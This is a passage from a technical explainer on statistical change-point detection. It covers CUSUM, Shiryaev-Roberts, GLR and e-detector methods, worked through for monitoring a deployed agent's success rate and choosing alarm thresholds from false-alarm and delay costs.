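After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ = +0.5 and the formula gives a mean delay of 10.3 observations. The correction matters much more for false alarms than for delay. Without it, b = 5 and the formula gives a mean delay of 8.0 and an ARL₀ of 285, which is too low by a factor of more than three. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses Siegmund's version because it is simple, and cites a 1993 recommendation by Woodall and Adams.

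The formula assumes normal data. For other distributions, a common choice is Brook and Evans's (1972) Markov-chain method. It replaces the continuous range of W with N levels spaced 2h/(2N − 1) apart, plus an alarm state that the chain never leaves. The distribution of a single step gives the probability of moving from each level to every other. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, apply the method to a CUSUM on squared residuals.

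With N = 3 and h = 5, the levels are 0, 2 and 4. For the Gaussian chart with no change, the probabilities are:

| From | To 0 | To 2 | To 4 | To alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9332 | 0.0666 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.3085 | 0.6247 | 0.0666 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.0062 | 0.3023 | 0.6247 | 0.0668 |

Each row gives one equation. From level 0, for example, the mean run length satisfies

L(0) = 1 + 0.9332 L(0) + 0.0666 L(2) + 0.0002 L(4).

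The average run lengths are the entries of (I − R)⁻¹**1**, where R is the matrix of probabilities of moving between the levels, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The first entry is the ARL from zero. Three levels are too coarse for practical use, but the result converges to the exact ARL as N grows. According to *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013), Champ and Rigdon showed in 1991 that this method is equivalent to solving Page's integral equation with the midpoint rule.

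These are the results for the upper sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5, beside values from a finer numerical solution that the statistics package SAS tabulates:

| Method | ARL₀ | Mean delay, shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian formula without correction | 285 | 8.0 |
| Siegmund's corrected formula | 938 | 10.3 |
| Markov chain with three levels | about 490 | 11.1 |
| SAS | 931 | 10.4 |

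Murguia and Ruths use bisection to find the threshold for a required ARL₀. They compute the false-alarm rate for a trial threshold, halve the search interval, and repeat until the rate matches the target.

Simulation is the simplest method to set up. The operator generates many streams without a change, runs the chart on each until it raises an alarm, and averages the run lengths. This works for any stream the operator can simulate. The standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 runs give ARL₀ with a standard error of about 1%. The software vendor SigmaXL says its program takes about a minute to do this many runs.

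Simulation also shows how much run lengths vary around their average. In SigmaXL's example, the mean run length is about 370 and the median is 255. Waits for a false alarm follow a roughly exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. Even with an ARL₀ of 931, a chart has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 observations.

All these figures assume that W starts at zero. An operator who is unsure whether a recent repair fixed an agent can instead start W partway to the threshold. Polunchenko traces this *headstart* to Lucas and Crosier. For the chart with h = 5, Siegmund's approximation suggests that starting at 2.5 cuts the mean delay for an already faulty agent from ten observations to about six. ARL₀ falls by only about 4%. If the repair did work, W soon drifts back to zero and the headstart has no further effect.

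### The comparison with Shewhart's chart

The upper CUSUM has a higher ARL₀ than the Shewhart chart (931 against 370) and a shorter delay (10.4 against 44), but part of the ARL₀ gap arises because the Shewhart chart detects shifts in both directions. With only an upper limit, its ARL₀ would be 741 and its delay would still be 44.

The alternative is a two-sided CUSUM. The false-alarm rates of the upper and lower sums add, so 1/ARL = 1/931 + 1/931 and ARL₀ falls to 465, the figure in the earlier table. The delay barely changes, because the lower sum almost never raises an alarm after an upward shift. According to JMP, another statistics package, the Shewhart chart outperforms this CUSUM for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations.

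Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0. By the rule k = δ/2, its limits are ideal for a shift of six standard deviations, which helps explain why it detects small shifts slowly.

### Small shifts, slow drift and the wrong variance

A shift smaller than k leaves the average step negative, so the sum still tends to fall after the change. The alarm then depends on a run of unusual observations, much as a false alarm does, and raising the threshold h adds much more delay than it does for a larger shift. In SAS's table for k = 0.5, raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 12.4 observations. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the delay increases from 142 to 251.

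The success-rate chart has the same weakness. Its break-even point is a failure rate of 14.5%, so if an agent's success rate slips from 90% to 87%, the statistic still drifts downward. With h = log 1000, the alarm would take about 1,600 tasks, compared with 140 for a fall to 80%.

A smaller k speeds up the detection of small shifts. According to SAS, a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8 detects the quarter-deviation shift in 84 observations on average instead of 142, but takes 11.4 instead of 10.4 to detect the larger shift. Its ARL₀ is also lower, at 737, so false alarms are more frequent.

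CUSUM is also designed for abrupt changes. Suppose a sensor's mean rises gradually, by 0.01 standard deviations per observation. With k = 0.5, the average step is negative until the 50th observation. Ignoring noise, the sum then takes about 32 more observations to reach h = 5, by which time the mean has moved by 0.8 standard deviations. Noise will often trigger the alarm earlier, but the sum's last zero before the alarm tends to mark when the drift became large enough to move the sum, which can be long after the drift began. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), a package for the R programming language, computes run lengths under drift, so an operator who expects gradual wear can design the chart for it.

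An error in σ mostly affects false alarms. If the true standard deviation is λ times the assumed one, the chart behaves like a correctly scaled one with k/λ and h/λ in place of k and h. ARL₀ grows roughly exponentially with the product of k and h, so a small error in σ can change it substantially. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, underestimating the standard deviation by a factor of 1.1 cuts ARL₀ from 938 to about 420 by Siegmund's formula. Bourazas finds that doubling the standard deviation reduces an ARL₀ of 200 to 14.7. Positive correlation between neighbouring observations also makes false alarms more frequent, even if σ is right. The upper sum can therefore raise an alarm when a sensor has become noisier but the mean has not risen.

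## How detection delay is traded against false alarms

A CUSUM with h = log 1000 needs about 140 tasks to detect the fall from 90% to 80% success, and a healthy agent sets it off about once in 37,000 tasks. Whether another rule can have the same ARL₀ and a shorter delay depends on how delay is measured, because a rule's delay varies with the time of the change and the data just before it.

### Three measures of delay

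No rule has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. Statisticians therefore combine the delays for all change points into one number. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes three ways to do this.

*Lorden's worst-case delay* is

sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(τ − ν + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{ν−1}].

Here E_ν is the mean when the change comes at ν, and (·)⁺ replaces negative values with zero. The "ess sup" is the largest value over all histories before the change, except those with probability zero. The criterion treats the change point as an unknown number with no probability distribution and allows the change to come at the worst possible moment, so it covers even an adversary who watches the monitor and triggers the change when the monitor's statistic is lowest.

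*Pollak's conditional delay* is

sup_ν E_ν[τ − ν + 1 | τ ≥ ν].

It also takes the worst change point, but averages over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm. It suits a change whose timing has nothing to do with the data, and it is never larger than Lorden's delay. (Some authors leave out the +1, which shortens every delay by one.)

*Shiryaev's average delay* requires a probability distribution for the change point ν. The distribution is usually geometric, so a healthy agent has the same probability ρ of degrading at every task. The aim is to minimise E[(τ − ν)⁺] while keeping the probability of a false alarm, P(τ < ν), at or below α. This probability is undefined if ν has no distribution, so Lorden and Pollak limit false alarms through ARL₀ instead.

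For CUSUM, Lorden's and Pollak's measures of delay are equal because the delay is longest when W is zero, as it is at the start of monitoring. The delay of 140 tasks is therefore the worst case by either measure. After a long healthy period W is usually above zero, so the average delay is nearer 130 tasks.

### Why ARL₀ is at least e^h

The lower bound of e^h on CUSUM's ARL₀ has a short proof, which uses the *Shiryaev-Roberts statistic*. Write Λₙ = f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ) for the likelihood ratio of one observation. CUSUM uses the largest of the products Λₖ × … × Λₙ over all possible change points k, whereas Shiryaev-Roberts adds them all:

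Rₙ = Σₖ Λₖ × … × Λₙ, or equivalently Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Λₙ with R₀ = 0.

If nothing has changed, Λₙ has mean 1, because weighting f₁(x)/f₀(x) by f₀(x) leaves f₁(x), which sums to 1. Given the past, Rₙ therefore has mean 1 + Rₙ₋₁, so Rₙ − n is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its present one.

By Doob's optional stopping theorem, Rₙ − n also has mean zero when the CUSUM raises its alarm, so E(R_τ) = E(τ) = ARL₀. (The theorem applies because Rₙ is at most n × e^h before the alarm, while the chance that the CUSUM is still running falls exponentially with n.) At the alarm, W_τ exceeds h, and e^(W_τ) is one of the products that make up R_τ. Hence

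ARL₀ = E(R_τ) ≥ E(e^(W_τ)) > e^h.

The inequality between R and e^W can fail just after a reset, when e^W is 1 and R may be smaller, but the proof uses it only when the alarm sounds.

The proof also shows why the bound is so loose in the running example. At a false alarm, e^W is between 1,000 and 2,000, but R averages 37,000. One task provides so little evidence that many neighbouring change points fit the data almost equally well, and R sums the likelihood ratios for all of them. Relying on the bound can therefore delay detection. An operator who wanted an ARL₀ of only 1,000 could set h to about 3.4 and detect the fall in about 60 tasks instead of 140.

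### The delay law

After the change, W rises by an average of I per observation. If h is about log(ARL₀), then

detection delay ≈ log(ARL₀)/I.

No rule can be much faster than CUSUM when ARL₀ is large. Take a mean shift of one standard deviation, for which I = 0.5, and suppose a rule caught nine in ten such shifts within 14 observations, whenever they occurred. The likelihood ratio of the 14 observations after a shift is below e⁷ ≈ 1,100 half the time, so for at least 40% of shifts the rule must raise an alarm on data with a ratio below 1,100. On an unchanged stream, the same data have a probability of at least 40%/1,100, or 0.036%. The rule would therefore give a false alarm in at least one of every 2,700 windows of 14 observations, and its ARL₀ could not exceed about 38,000. A rule with an ARL₀ of a million has to be slower.

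For normally distributed data and a mean shift of δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. With an ARL₀ of one million, the delays are:

| Shift (standard deviations) | I | Delay by the law | Delay by Siegmund's formula | Added delay if ARL₀ is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 110 | 86 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,760 | 1,500 | 460 |

A longer ARL₀ adds little delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, going from one false alarm per million observations to one per billion adds only 14 observations to the delay. Halving the shift, however, roughly quadruples the delay.

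The law overstates the delay for small shifts, because the threshold that gives the required ARL₀ is then well below log(ARL₀). Siegmund's formula leads to a better approximation,

detection delay ≈ (log(I × ARL₀) − 1)/I.

For the agent, this gives a delay of 144 tasks, close to the true 140, while the simple law gives 237. The simple law is still accurate for the *extra* delay from a longer ARL₀, because both formulas add log(10)/I each time ARL₀ increases tenfold.

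Simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee show the same pattern when false alarms are measured by their probability. They used Shiryaev's procedure to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of the change at each observation. The average delay was 13.9 observations when the false-alarm probability was 0.56%, 18.6 at 0.056% and 27.6 at 0.00056%. Each tenfold reduction in that probability added about 4.6 observations to the average delay.

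### The optimality theorems

Lorden introduced his criterion in 1971 and proved that CUSUM is *asymptotically optimal* under it, meaning that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as ARL₀ grows. This result does not rule out a growing difference between the two delays.

In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal for every γ above 1, not only in the limit of large γ. If the observations are independent, f₀ and f₁ are known, and h gives CUSUM an ARL₀ of exactly γ, then no rule with an ARL₀ of γ or more has a smaller Lorden delay. In the running example, every rule that averages at least 37,000 tasks between false alarms has a worst-case delay of at least 140 tasks.

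Pollak thought Lorden's criterion too pessimistic and proposed his own in 1985. He also started the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R at a random value instead of zero, drawn from the distribution that R settles into on a healthy stream that has not yet caused an alarm. The average delay is then the same for every change point. Pollak proved that this delay exceeds the best possible one by an amount that shrinks to zero as ARL₀ grows.

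According to Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du's *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), practitioners had not used Pollak's version, because its starting distribution is rarely available in closed form. Moustakides and colleagues found in 2011 that a well-chosen fixed starting value performs slightly better. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky had proved in 2010 that the version with a fixed starting value is exactly optimal in two particular models, but the general problem of minimising Pollak's delay for a given ARL₀ was still open in 2013.

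Lai's 1998 paper gives the general lower bound behind the delay law. Every rule with an ARL₀ of at least γ has a Pollak delay of at least log(γ)/I, up to a relative error that shrinks to zero as γ grows. CUSUM attains this bound, so it is asymptotically optimal by Pollak's criterion too. The result also covers dependent observations if the operator computes each likelihood ratio conditionally on the past. The information number I is then the long-run average of these log-likelihood ratios after the change, and for a learned controller it can depend on the controller's policy.

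### Shiryaev's procedure

Shiryaev solved his own version of the problem in the early 1960s. The best rule tracks pₙ, the probability that the change has already happened given the data so far, and raises an alarm when pₙ reaches a fixed level. Each update has two steps. The monitor first allows for a change at the next observation,

q = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ,

and then applies Bayes' rule,

pₙ = qΛₙ / (qΛₙ + 1 − q).

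Let pₙ be the probability, given the first n observations, that the change has already happened. If the monitor raises an alarm only when pₙ ≥ 1 − α, the false-alarm probability is at most α, because an alarm at time n is false with probability 1 − pₙ.

As ρ approaches zero, pₙ/((1 − pₙ)ρ) converges to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R. When changes are rare, Shiryaev's rule is therefore almost the same as raising an alarm once R reaches (1 − α)/(αρ). If the agent degrades once in 10,000 tasks on average and the operator accepts a 5% chance that an alarm is false, the threshold is 0.95/(0.05 × 0.0001) = 190,000. By the martingale argument, ARL₀ is also at least 190,000 tasks, which is 19 times the average wait for a real change and about what a rate of one false alarm in twenty requires.

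The weakness of Shiryaev's procedure is that it needs a fixed value for ρ. An operator with years of maintenance records may be able to estimate one, but a newly deployed agent has no such history. An update or a new group of users can also make a change far more likely on one day than on another.

### Shiryaev-Roberts or CUSUM?

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared the procedures on a mean shift of half a standard deviation. They set each procedure's ARL₀ to 1,000 using 5,000 simulated runs. Every procedure was slowest when the change came at the first observation. CUSUM had the shortest delay in that case, as Moustakides's theorem requires. Shiryaev-Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's procedure detected later changes faster than CUSUM did.

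Later changes are more common for a monitor that runs for months. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, point out that the usual criteria measure performance only up to the first alarm, whereas many surveillance systems restart after each one. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in 2009 that if the monitor restarts from zero after every false alarm and the change comes only after many of them, Shiryaev-Roberts has the smallest average delay of any rule with the same ARL₀. These assumptions fit the monitoring of a deployed agent better than Lorden's criterion does, unless someone can time the change to exploit the monitor's state.

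The choice rarely matters much, because the detection delay of both procedures has the same leading term, log(ARL₀)/I. CUSUM has the practical advantage that W also gives an estimate of the change point.

### When ARL₀ misleads

A mean run length fully describes the false alarms only if run lengths are roughly exponentially (or geometrically) distributed. This holds for the standard procedures when the data are independent and ARL₀ is large.

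With other data, early false alarms can be common even when the mean run length is long. Suppose an operator sets up monitors from short baseline recordings. For half of the monitors, the noise estimate is too low, and they give a false alarm every 2,000 observations on average. For the other half, it is too high, and they give one every 1,998,000. The mean run length is one million, yet about half of the monitors raise a false alarm within the first 10,000 observations, compared with 1% if run lengths were exponential with the same mean.

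Polunchenko and colleagues credit Tartakovsky with this criticism of ARL₀ and with a stricter alternative. The operator chooses a window of m observations and requires that, wherever the window begins, the chance of a false alarm within it is at most α, given no earlier alarm. The mixed monitors above would violate this requirement in their first window.

### Many monitors at once

False-alarm rates add up across monitors. If a thousand agents each have a monitor with an ARL₀ of one million steps, the operator gets a false alarm about every thousand steps. To get only one per million steps across all the agents, the operator needs to raise each monitor's ARL₀ to one billion. This raises h by log 1000 ≈ 6.9 and adds 6.9/I observations to the delay, or about 14 for a shift of one standard deviation. For the fall from 90% to 80% success, it adds about 156 tasks, which more than doubles the delay.

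An operator of many agents may care more about the share of alarms that are false, whose expected value is the *false discovery rate*. If each agent degrades once in a million steps on average and ARL₀ is also a million, about half of the alarms are false. Halme and Koivunen explain why this rate is hard to limit for every possible set of change points. If no agent ever changes, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any alarm. Keeping that chance below 5% forever requires thresholds that rise over time, so late changes take very long to detect. Dandapanthula and Ramdas proposed a weaker limit in 2025, which allows a higher false discovery rate the longer monitoring lasts.

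Having many monitors helps when one cause, such as a faulty software update, affects many agents. If the streams are independent, their information numbers add. Ten agents that fall from 90% to 80% together have a combined information number of 0.444 per round of tasks, compared with 0.0444 for one agent, so a CUSUM on their combined log-likelihood ratios detects the fall in about a tenth as many rounds. A related method, which Mei published in 2010, adds the agents' separate CUSUM statistics and also works well when the change reaches agents at different times.

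### A simulation of daily drift monitoring

Many companies monitor machine-learning systems without sequential theory. Once a day they compare a batch of new inputs with a reference set and raise an alarm if the two look different enough. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of such monitoring on Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features per person, using daily batches of 50 to 500 people and five runs per setting.

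Singh tested five detectors:

- The population stability index (PSI) compares histograms of a feature.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares its cumulative distributions.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all features together.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new data from reference data.

One experiment had no drift. In another, people's ages rose gradually over ten days by a total of 5 to 20 years. These are the averages, with the drift results for batches of 200:

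| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Drift days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Drift days with an alarm, 20-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | never |
| Adversarial | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |

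PSI constantly raises alarms on small batches because its threshold is fixed at 0.2. With ten histogram bins and n people in a batch, the index averages about 9/n even when nothing has changed. For a batch of 50, this is 0.18, so chance alone will often push one of the 14 features over the threshold.

The KS test did best overall, but its false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from a single false alarm in 150 simulated days (an average of 0.2 days out of 30 over five runs).

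Singh also applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The published false-alarm counts are identical with and without it, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it reduced false alarms but also reduced detection. Its effect on detection remains unmeasured, because the detection rates cover only uncorrected runs. For a set of CUSUMs, the delay law can be used to estimate the effect. Cutting the false-alarm rate of each of 14 monitors by a factor of 14 adds log 14 ≈ 2.6 to h, which delays detection by about 5 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and about 530 for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

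### Choosing h from costs

An operator who can put a price on false alarms and on delay doesn't need to pick ARL₀ by convention. Let c be the cost of investigating a false alarm, d the extra cost of each task that a degraded agent handles, and ρ the probability per task that a healthy agent degrades. If changes are rare, the average cost per task is about

c/ARL₀ + ρ × d × (detection delay).

Raising h by a small amount ε lowers the first term by the fraction ε and adds ε/I tasks to the delay. The two effects balance when

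ARL₀ = c × I/(ρ × d).

Suppose an investigation costs $200 and each failed task costs $5. A degraded agent fails an extra 10% of its tasks, so d is $0.50. If the agent degrades once in 10,000 tasks, the best ARL₀ is 200 × 0.0444/(0.0001 × 0.50) ≈ 178,000 tasks, which corresponds to h ≈ 8.5.

| h | ARL₀ | Delay (tasks) | False alarms, cost per 10,000 tasks | Delay, cost per 10,000 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
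| 5.45 | 8,400 | 107 | $238 | $54 | $292 |
| 6.91 | 37,000 | 140 | $54 | $70 | $124 |
| 8.47 | 178,000 | 176 | $11 | $88 | $99 |
| 10 | 820,000 | 210 | $2 | $105 | $107 |

The combined loss from false alarms and detection delay rises steeply when the threshold h is too low and slowly when it is too high, so an operator who is unsure how to weigh the two should lean towards a higher h. A higher h also reduces alarm fatigue, where engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

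A very large d lowers the best ARL₀. If one bad action could cost $10,000 and a degraded agent takes one such action every hundred tasks, d is $100 and the best ARL₀ is about 890 tasks. At 100 tasks a day, the operator should accept a false alarm about every nine days.

It also changes if the damage compounds, as when an agent's errors corrupt data it later relies on. Poor proved in 1998 that a modified CUSUM is optimal when the penalty grows exponentially with the delay. If each further task of delay does β times as much damage as the one before, the monitor adds log β to every step of the sum. With β = 1.01, the break-even failure rate, above which W tends to rise, falls from 14.5% to 13.3%. The monitor then responds to milder declines, but its threshold must be higher to keep the same ARL₀.

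## When the distributions before or after the change are unknown

CUSUM is optimal only if the operator knows both f₀ and f₁. The operator of a deployed agent usually has to estimate f₀ from baseline data and guess f₁.

A wrong guess at f₁ lengthens the detection delay. The table below compares two CUSUMs on an agent whose success rate starts at 90%, each with an ARL₀ of 37,000 tasks. The first always sets f₁ to 80%, and the second sets it to the rate the agent actually falls to.

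| Success rate after the change | Delay if f₁ is 80% (tasks) | Delay if f₁ is the true rate (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,600 | 900 |
| 80% | 140 | 140 |
| 60% | 34 | 26 |

The guess at f₁ matters most when the decline is milder than the operator planned for. A wrong f₀, by contrast, changes how often false alarms occur.

### Searching over possible shifts

The *generalized likelihood ratio* (GLR) test estimates f₁ from the data instead of relying on a guess. For each possible change point, it fits a post-change distribution to the observations since then and computes their log-likelihood ratio. The test statistic is the largest of these ratios.

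For normally distributed data with an unknown shift in the mean, the search has a simple answer. Suppose r observations have arrived since the candidate change point, and S is their sum in standard units. A shift of δ has a log-likelihood ratio of δS − rδ²/2, which is largest when δ equals the average S/r. The statistic is therefore

GLRₙ = max S²/(2r),

where the maximum is over all candidate change points. Eight observations that average 1.5 standard deviations above the old mean score 9, and so do 50 observations that average 0.6. One threshold thus covers both short, large shifts and long, small ones.

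Searching over many candidates for f₁ makes the threshold h harder to set. On an unchanged stream, the likelihood ratio for any fixed f₁ has mean 1, but the largest of many such ratios has a mean above 1. The bound ARL₀ ≥ e^h relies on a mean of 1, so it no longer holds, and the operator has to find h by simulation or approximation.

It also costs some delay. Halme and Koivunen cite a lower bound for K unknown parameters: no procedure can keep I × delay below about

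log(ARL₀) + (K/2) log log(ARL₀)

for every possible shift. With one unknown parameter and an ARL₀ of 37,000, the second term is about 1.2. Dividing by I gives roughly 27 extra tasks for a fall to 80% and 255 for a fall to 87%. On this rough reckoning, a GLR test would be somewhat slower than the CUSUM in the table at 80%, where the operator's guess was right, and faster at 87%.

With many unknown parameters, the second term dominates. If 100 sensors can each shift by an unknown amount and ARL₀ is 1,000, the first term is 6.9 and the second is 97. Halme and Koivunen simulated this case with six procedures. Those that discount weak signals from individual sensors detected the change fastest when only one sensor had shifted, but a procedure that shrinks its estimates of the shifts did better when many had shifted slightly.

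### Keeping the computation finite

CUSUM needs to store only its last value, but the GLR test generally has to store all past observations, because a new observation can change the best-fitting shift for every candidate change point. Operators therefore often restrict the search to the last w observations. According to Wang and Xie, this *window-limited* version stores w observations and generally takes at least w² operations per step. For a few models, including a shift in a normal mean, they cite newer algorithms that compute the statistic efficiently.

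The window also limits which changes the test can detect. In the running example, a fall to 87% produces 0.0046 units of evidence per task. A window of 200 tasks therefore holds less than one unit on average, far below any useful threshold, and the test would almost never detect the fall. Reliable detection would require a window of well over a thousand tasks. The operator doesn't have to guess f₁, but still has to choose the smallest shift worth detecting in order to set the window length.

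A *mixture* test averages the likelihood ratio over possible shifts instead of taking the largest. The simplest version runs several detectors, each with its own f₁ and weight, and raises an alarm when the weighted sum of their statistics, on the likelihood-ratio scale, reaches the threshold. The sum is at least as large as any one weighted term, so giving a detector weight 1/3 raises its effective threshold by at most log 3 ≈ 1.1 on the log scale. For a fall to 80%, this delays detection by up to 25 tasks, about as much as the GLR test's search does. A mixture is easier to calibrate, because an average of ratios with mean 1 also has mean 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that replacing the average with a maximum generally loses this guarantee.

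Another method estimates the shift from the previous w observations and uses the estimate in CUSUM's next step:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁) + log(f(xₙ; θ̂)/f₀(xₙ)).

The estimate θ̂ must leave out xₙ. Otherwise it would fit the newest observation too well, and the ratio would average more than 1 even without a change. This version keeps CUSUM's recursion, but its estimate is poor just after a change because the window still holds mostly pre-change data.

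### How an error in the baseline changes ARL₀

Wang and Xie assume that operators have enough baseline data to estimate f₀ accurately. The amount required is larger than it may seem. Take the upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, for which Siegmund's formula gives an ARL₀ of 938. Suppose the operator's estimate of the baseline mean is 0.1 standard deviations too low. Every standardised observation is then 0.1 too high, and the average step before any change is −0.4 instead of −0.5. The formula now gives

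ARL₀ ≈ (e^4.93 − 4.93 − 1)/0.32 ≈ 415.

An estimate that is 0.1 too high raises ARL₀ to about 2,260 but slows detection. Errors of this size are common with 100 independent baseline observations, because the standard error of the mean is then 0.1. The operator would need about 8,000 observations to reduce the typical effect on ARL₀ to 10%.

The success-rate monitor is just as sensitive. If the operator believes that a healthy agent succeeds on 90% of tasks but the true rate is 88%, the average step is

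0.12 × 0.693 − 0.88 × 0.118 ≈ −0.020

instead of −0.037. ARL₀ falls from 37,000 tasks to about 3,800. An 88% agent produces a record of 90% or better on 500 baseline tasks roughly one time in eleven.

The operator could keep updating the baseline while the agent runs, which reduces the baseline's error over time. But if the agent's performance declines slowly, the updated baseline declines with it and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

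### CUSUM on standardised values

Operators who don't want to assume any particular distribution often run a CUSUM on standardised values. To detect a fall in reward, they estimate the baseline mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ and compute

Lₙ = max(0, Lₙ₋₁ + (μ̂ − xₙ)/σ̂ − k).

This is the lower sum of the factory chart, applied to data that need not be normally distributed. It is called a *nonparametric CUSUM* because its steps are not log-likelihood ratios of a specified model. It requires only that the average step be negative before the change and positive afterwards. This condition holds if the mean falls by more than k standard deviations and the baseline estimates are accurate.

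Giving up the likelihood ratio may make little difference. For the 90% agent, μ̂ is 0.9 and σ̂ is 0.3, so a fall to 80% is a third of a standard deviation and k is 1/6. A success subtracts 0.5 from L and a failure adds 2.83, so one failure offsets 5.7 successes, compared with 5.9 in the likelihood-ratio version. With equivalent thresholds, the two monitors therefore raise alarms at nearly the same times.

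The threshold h is hard to set without a model of the data. Siegmund's formula for normal data gives h ≈ 21.7 for an ARL₀ of 37,000, but on this stream of successes and failures, that threshold gives an ARL₀ of only about 10,000, because failures are rare but each one moves the sum a long way. An operator can set h more accurately by resampling the baseline data, as described below for reward streams, but the result still depends on how well a finite recording represents normal operation.

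### Evidence as a bet

An *e-process* gives a guarantee against false alarms without a model of the data. It is a sequence of nonnegative numbers, E₁, E₂, …, that measure the evidence so far against a null hypothesis such as "the agent's mean reward is at least 0.9". While the hypothesis holds, the expected value of the process is at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning any time chosen using only the data so far.

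*Ville's inequality* limits how often such a process becomes large. If the null hypothesis holds, then for any c > 0,

P(Eₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, consider stopping the process when it first reaches c, or at a deadline if it hasn't reached c by then. The stopped process has an expected value of at most 1, and its value is at least c if it reached c. The chance of reaching c by the deadline is therefore at most 1/c, however late the deadline is.

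For a reward X between 0 and 1 whose mean should be at least m, an operator can build an e-process by multiplying one factor per observation:

Eₙ = (1 + λ(m − X₁)) × … × (1 + λ(m − Xₙ)), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/(1 − m).

The upper limit on λ keeps every factor nonnegative, even when X = 1. If the mean reward given the past is always at least m, each factor has a conditional mean of at most 1, so the product is an e-process. The product is also the fortune of an operator who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next reward will be below m. No strategy for these bets has a positive expected profit while the mean reward stays at or above m, so a large fortune is evidence that the mean has fallen below m.

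With m = 0.9 and λ = 10/9 ≈ 1.11, a success gives the factor 1 − (10/9) × 0.1 ≈ 0.89 and a failure gives 1 + (10/9) × 0.9 = 2. These are the likelihood ratios for a success rate of 0.8 against 0.9. In general, λ = (m − q)/(m(1 − m)) gives the likelihood ratio for a fall from m to q. This is the formula in Saha and Ramdas (2026), *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, with the sign reversed to detect a fall.

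The e-process, however, also allows partial credit. For example, a reward of 0.5 gives the factor 1.44. The rewards need not be independent or identically distributed, so tasks may vary in difficulty, as long as the expected reward never drops below m while the agent is healthy.

The best λ depends on the size of the fall. If the agent declines only to 87%, bets with λ = 1.11 tend to lose money, because the logarithm of the product falls by an average of 0.012 per task. With λ = 0.33, it rises by an average of 0.0046 per task, the highest rate for any λ. The spread of the rewards also affects how quickly a change can be detected. Saha and Ramdas tested the claim that a mean was 0.3 on data whose mean was 0.5, averaging over many values of λ. To reach evidence of 100,000 to 1, their method needed a median of 153 observations when the data were zeros and ones, but only 28 when they clustered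 around 0.5. So the same change in average reward is much easier to detect with a finely graded score than with a pass-or-fail one, provided the graded scores vary little.

### From e-processes to e-detectors

An e-process that starts on the day of deployment sinks while the agent is healthy, like an SPRT without a lower boundary. Shin and colleagues solved this by starting a new e-process at every observation. Write Lₙ for the newest factor, here 1 + λ(m − Xₙ). Adding up all the e-processes gives a Shiryaev-Roberts-type statistic, and taking the largest gives a CUSUM-type one:

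Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) (Shiryaev-Roberts type)

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) (CUSUM type)

Both start at M₀ = 0. The recursions are the same as for known distributions, except that Lₙ need not be a likelihood ratio.

Both statistics are *e-detectors*, which means that E(M_τ) ≤ E(τ) for any stopping time τ while nothing has changed. By time τ, the monitor has started τ e-processes, each with an expected value of at most 1, so their sum has an expected value of at most E(τ). The CUSUM-type statistic is never larger than the sum. If the operator raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold A, then

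ARL₀ = E(τ) ≥ E(M_τ) ≥ A.

This is the argument behind the e^h bound, but it now holds for every way the agent can be healthy. The chance of a false alarm within the first n observations is also at most n/A. With a threshold A of one million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 observations is at most 1%, which a long ARL₀ alone does not ensure.

Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts type when the operator has no good model of the baseline. At the same threshold, it has the same guarantee as the CUSUM type and never raises an alarm later. In the running example, a threshold of 1,000 gives the Shiryaev-Roberts type an ARL₀ between 1,000 and about 2,000 tasks, because the last failure can at most double the statistic. The CUSUM type has an ARL₀ of 37,000 tasks at that threshold, far more than the operator asked for.

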